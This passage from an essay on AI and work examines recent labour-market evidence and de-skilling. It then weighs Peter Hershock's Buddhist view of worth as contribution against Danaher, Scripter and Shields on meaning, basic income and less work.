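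American unemployment was about 4.5 per cent in late 2025, roughly a percentage point higher than when the National Academies panel found jobs plentiful. That is far from mass unemployment, and the rise may have had little to do with AI. An economist interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2025) estimated that AI's abilities overlapped with about 35 per cent of the tasks in labour-market data, but thought it "too early to tell" how much disruption would follow.

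Changes within jobs may be easier to miss than changes in the number of jobs. *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*, from the human-resources association SHRM, estimates that 23.2 million American jobs, or 15.1 per cent, are already at least half automated. Its researchers expect far more jobs to change than to disappear. In a May interview with Fortune (2026), Nela Richardson, chief economist of ADP, whose records cover about one in six American workers, spoke of a "great job unbundling". According to the magazine's summary, she thinks the debate about AI and white-collar work is almost entirely about the wrong thing.

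None of the payroll, survey or firm data described here extends beyond 2025, and the best AI systems have improved a great deal since then. A finding of no effect in Denmark in 2024 is weak evidence of what employers will do with systems that can work unsupervised for hours.

The fall in junior hiring could also do damage that takes years to appear. People usually become experts by doing the simpler parts of a job under supervision. If firms give those parts to software, in ten years they may be advertising for experienced accountants and programmers while the people who might have gained that experience are in other work or unemployed. This would be structural unemployment in the ordinary economic sense, and it could happen even if machines never became able to do the expert work.

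## Loss of work as a loss of meaning and worth, from the 2021 book onward

Hershock would worry more about the skills trainee accountants never gain than about their job prospects. In the Harvard lecture, which he gave while writing the 2021 book, he said it was "even more concerning" that people were handing over remembering, research and other effortful practices to machines. He called the result the de-skilling of humanity and compared it to muscles that waste away without exercise.

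Hershock has said less about jobs since then, and his 2025 essay does not mention them. He never explicitly argues that people who lose their work lose their worth, so the argument below is reconstructed from what he says about skill, effort and other people.

### How people lose a practice

Hershock complained in the lecture that students now think research means going online, finding some material and putting it into different words. In 2020, a search engine assisted with this, but the student still had to choose what to read and reword it. A language model can now replace the student in both tasks and produce a finished essay. The student has been de-skilled if, after several years of this, they cannot tell a sound study from a poor one or notice what a summary has left out.

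In the published conversation about Hershock's book, he and Richard distinguish getting information on demand from "the hard labor of incorporating knowledge". Incorporating knowledge changes the learner. Someone who spends a month in an archive comes out with a report and better judgement about the next archive, while a smart service can supply only the report.

The comparison with muscles fits an experienced researcher who starts relying on AI, gets rusty and could probably recover with practice. It fits a first-year student less well, because she never acquires the skill in the first place. Her teachers may not notice, because her essays are good. Hershock gives no measurements of either effect in the lecture.

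His example of remembering is less worrying. He says his younger son is unusual for his generation because he knows a few phone numbers by heart and can give directions to his home. Forgetting phone numbers seems to do little harm, so Hershock needs a way to tell which abilities matter. Effort alone can't be the test, since washing clothes by hand takes plenty of it. His ideal of relational virtuosity suggests a better test, which is whether a practice makes people more skilled at responding to each other. Remembering phone numbers hardly matters by that test, while parenting matters a great deal.

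A smart service can also provide something nobody was providing before. In the abstract of a talk, Hershock grants that smart health care could reach the half of humanity that lacks basic health services. A diagnostic program in a village without a doctor would not take any doctor's job.

### Convenience against commitment

Hershock treats de-skilling as a predicament, by which he means a conflict among people's own values. If a student asks an AI for an essay and gets a good one, an engineer has nothing to fix, but the student may also have wanted to become someone who could write it. Hershock told Richard that intelligent technology scales up competition, convenience and choice at the expense of coordination and commitment.

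Commitment conflicts with choice because it means giving up options. Anyone learning the guitar has to practise on evenings when they could watch any of thousands of films. Hershock says he has never had a radio in the house, so when he wants music he has to play it himself. In his 2020 journal article, he describes the bodhisattva, a Buddhist ideal of someone who vows to help free all beings from suffering. A bodhisattva's freedom comes from keeping that vow in whatever circumstances arise. Hershock contrasts this with "heavenly" lives in which technology removes the need to learn from mistakes.

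In the lecture, Hershock calls freedom of choice "cheap and easy". A cleaner with two jobs might disagree, because a dishwasher or a delivered meal could free the hour she needs to practise the guitar. Convenience undermines commitment only if people spend the time it saves on something worse. Hershock thinks the attention economy makes this likely, but whether he is right depends on how people use their time.

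In his interview with AI & Faith, Hershock discussed a future in which technology engineers spiritual experience, so that nobody has to make an effort to develop. He compared too much comfort to the Buddhist god realm, where the gods have long and very pleasant lives but lack the struggles that would lead them to awakening. Human life has a better balance of pleasure and difficulty.

The comparison with gods does not transfer easily to unemployment. A laid-off warehouse worker who spends her days filling in benefit forms and worrying about the rent does not live like a god, though the warehouse's owner might. The comparison would apply to workers only if automation made a society rich and the owners shared the gains. Even then, it would be a reason to keep some difficulty in life, which people can find in raising children or learning a language as well as in a job.

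### Worth as contribution

Hershock's view of worth follows from his claim that relations are more basic than the people they connect. He told Richard that "each of us is only what we mean for others". In the 2025 essay, he explains a similar idea by contrasting a zoo, where many species live side by side, with a healthy ecosystem, where the differences between species help them sustain one another. He thinks people should likewise differ *for* each other, in ways that the others value, as well as *from* each other.

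An argument from lost work to lost worth could then run as follows:

1. People's worth lies in what they contribute to others.
2. Paid work is the main way in which people contribute.
3. So people who lose their paid work lose most of their worth.

Hershock holds something close to the first premise. The second is false of many people, including most parents of small children and anyone who nurses a sick relative at home. A wage is what an employer will pay for a contribution, which may differ greatly from its value to the people who receive it. A man who loses an office job and starts looking after his father may come to mean more to others than he did before. Hershock's view is therefore a reason not to tie worth to jobs. He told AI & Faith, without mentioning any need for an employer, that people who aim to become more valuable to others will probably be all right.

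Many contributions are hard to make without a paid job. Scripter reports an argument by Kim and Scheller-Wolf (2019) that paid work helps people contribute because it organises them and supplies the technology they need. A surgical nurse, for example, can do very little of that work at home. Volunteers can set up their own organisations, but they still need funding for premises.

The word "only" in Hershock's remark is more troubling. If people are only what they mean for others, someone who means nothing to anybody has no worth. A worker whose customers prefer the machine has moved a little in that direction, since customers help decide whether her contribution is valuable. Hershock could reply that people can mean something to others without being useful to them, as a baby does to its parents.

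That reply works better for the baby than for a lonely man of 55 whose workmates were his only company. The liberal idea that every individual has worth protects him even if nobody appreciates him. Hershock wants to abandon the liberal idea of the individual, so he would need a replacement that protects this man equally well.

### Whether people can find meaning elsewhere

The philosopher John Danaher is much more optimistic about losing work. As Scripter explains, Danaher (2017) defines work as using a skill for economic reward and argues that people can also achieve excellence, help society, find company and gain status outside it. They already do so in hobbies and voluntary activities, and would do so more if they didn't have to spend their days earning money. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher adds that paid work is "structurally bad", partly because of its hierarchies and the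 limited control it gives workers, so losing it could be an improvement. The economist Daniel Susskind suggests that work may give people meaning mainly because they spend so much of their lives doing it.

Hershock's account of worth supports Danaher up to a point, since people can contribute without pay. But Hershock fears that smart services could also take over teaching, research and much of parenting, which would leave people who lose their jobs with fewer of the worthwhile alternatives that Danaher relies on. Danaher partly shares this worry, and accepts that AI could cut people off from moral and intellectual pursuits as well as from employment.

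Scripter grants that work need not be a source of meaning, but he objects that other sources may not be open to a particular person. He calls this the "accessibility problem". A designer who loses her job may have neither the training nor the desire to find consolation in music or sport. People build their identities over many years around what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "ground projects", the undertakings that give them a reason to go on living. A woman who has driven lorries for 25 years and thinks of herself as a driver can't replace that identity by choosing from a list of good hobbies.

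Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". If the driver's firm goes bankrupt, she suffers a whack but can drive for another firm. If self-driving lorries quickly eliminate the occupation, she suffers both. A new job at the same pay would replace her income, but she might still grieve for the old one. The harm Scripter describes can therefore occur even if the economy creates plenty of new jobs.

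He also points out that society still treats a job as a sign of respectability, so people who lose one often lose standing too. He cites Anne Case and Angus Deaton's study of "deaths of despair" in the United States, which links lost work to the decline of marriage, community and self-respect. The study is evidence that unemployment can do more than reduce income. But it was not about AI, and because churches, unions and family life were weakening at the same time, it can't show how much harm the loss of work did on its own.

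Scripter is persuasive about people already in mid-career. He limits his claim to the period before a society has learned to live with much less work, and accepts that later generations might not miss jobs they never had. Even if Danaher is right about those generations, he has little to offer the driver.

A Buddhist might answer Scripter differently. In his 2025 essay, Hershock says Buddhists see all things as lacking any fixed identity, so the driver's grief may come partly from clinging to one. She might find that idea helpful after years of practice, but offering it in response to a redundancy notice would be cruel and would serve her employer's interests.

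### A Buddhist case for less work

Shields (2026), in *Right Livelihood in an Age of Bullshit Jobs*, argues that Buddhists should try to need fewer jobs rather than look for better ones. He doesn't cite Hershock, though his essay appeared in the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*, which published Soraj Hongladarom's review of Hershock's book in 2022. He starts from Right Livelihood, the part of the Buddhist path that forbids trading in weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants and poisons. Shields thinks it should lead people to refuse harmful work altogether, whereas modern writers often turn it into advice about finding meaningful employment.

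Shields combines this with Marx. Buddhists trace suffering to craving, and Shields argues that capitalism turns craving into an institution, because firms must keep accumulating regardless of what people need. He also draws on the anthropologist David Graeber, who used the term "bullshit jobs" for well-paid jobs that even the people doing them think are pointless. If Graeber is right, someone could lose such a job, along with her income and status, without contributing any less to others. Hershock's account of worth would imply the same.

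Shields rejects the idea that paid employment is "the axis of human dignity". He proposes a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a modern form of *dāna*, the generosity with which lay Buddhists support monks and nuns. He thinks guaranteed services such as housing and health care may be better still, because governments could use cash payments as an excuse to cut public provision. He also suggests a working week of 20 or even 15 hours, which would leave more time for care, politics and spiritual practice.

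Hershock uses monasteries as a precedent for a respected life without wages, though he concedes that monks and nuns depend on lay people who work. Machines could in principle do some of that work, but only if their owners were as generous as the lay donors.

People could do less labour, as Shields wants, and still keep making an effort, as Hershock wants, if they put that effort into unpaid activities. Shields's attack on corporate mindfulness is harder to reconcile with Hershock's views. Shields argues that firms teach meditation so that employees will endure bad conditions, citing Amazon's meditation booths for warehouse staff. Hershock's main advice to individuals is to train their attention, which could serve the same purpose. He does say in the lecture that individual practice is not enough and that "we need systemic level change", but Shields is much more specific about what should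 change.

### What Hershock's remedies would do for a displaced worker

In the conversation with Richard, Hershock says he has written about data governance and education in the book, but that what comes next "will have to be improvised". One application of his idea, which he does not make there himself, is that better data rules might let employees refuse to have their work records used to train a replacement, or charge for them. This would help bookkeepers who still have jobs more than it would help a 45-year-old bookkeeper who has already lost hers to software.

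Hershock does not use "education" to mean retraining. He says learning should not be a means to an end such as a degree, and that no universal curriculum can produce virtuosic graduates. He also thinks it presumptuous to tell future generations what to do, since earlier generations would have recommended fossil fuels and trained women only for domestic life. His approach is sensible when nobody can name the jobs of 2050, because people who like learning will adapt more easily than people with one narrow qualification. But the bookkeeper has to pay her rent this month, and employers may want a certificate.

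In the interview with AI & Faith, Hershock suggests "digital fasting" for individuals and "data strikes" for groups, arguing that AI systems cannot improve without people's data. A strike works when the strikers can withhold something the other side needs, but the bookkeeper no longer produces records at work, and the software has already been trained on the old ones. Developers can also improve some systems without new data from users, for example by training them on mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. Data strikes would therefore be most useful to people who are still employed, and the strikes would need to begin before the replacement was ready.

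The 2025 essay sets four conditions for a better relationship with intelligent technology:

- It should support intelligent human practices, instead of first supplementing and then supplanting them.
- It should encourage concentration instead of distraction.
- It should promote freedom of attention and of intention.
- It should create settings in which people can develop, through effort, their skill in appreciating and contributing to others.

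The first condition has the most to do with jobs, since it would favour software that helps a bookkeeper over software that replaces her. Hershock is inconsistent about software that only helps. In the lecture he accepted machines that supplement human practices and objected only to machines that supplant them. In his journal article of the same year, and again in the essay, he treats supplementing as a possible step towards supplanting. That is realistic, because an employer may need fewer staff once they have better software. But he doesn't explain how a firm could support its staff's work without supplementing it, or who would stop the firm from dismissing people it no longer needed.

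The second and third conditions would protect the bookkeeper from spending her time out of work on her phone. The fourth comes closest to giving her something to do. It could justify public money for community workshops, adult education or the care of elderly neighbours, but Hershock does not name any such institution or say who would pay.

Hershock mentions neither basic income nor retraining courses in the lecture, the conversation, the interview or the essay. His remark to Richard about inequity suggests what he might think of basic income. He says that compensating people for misfortunes they did not cause is better than ignoring them but no longer good enough, and that the aim should be ever better inclusion. Scripter reaches a similar view for a different reason. He suspects that a basic income may be necessary but doubts that it can make up for the loss of an identity. Neither objection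 is a reason to withhold the money, because the bookkeeper will find it easier to become valuable to her neighbours if she can afford to go on living near them.

Hershock came closest to an employment policy when he mentioned, during the pandemic, that schools could hire more teachers. Governments could also hire more nurses and carers. This would create paid jobs in the practices he most wants people to keep, and some displaced workers could train for them. He has not developed the idea, and it would be expensive.
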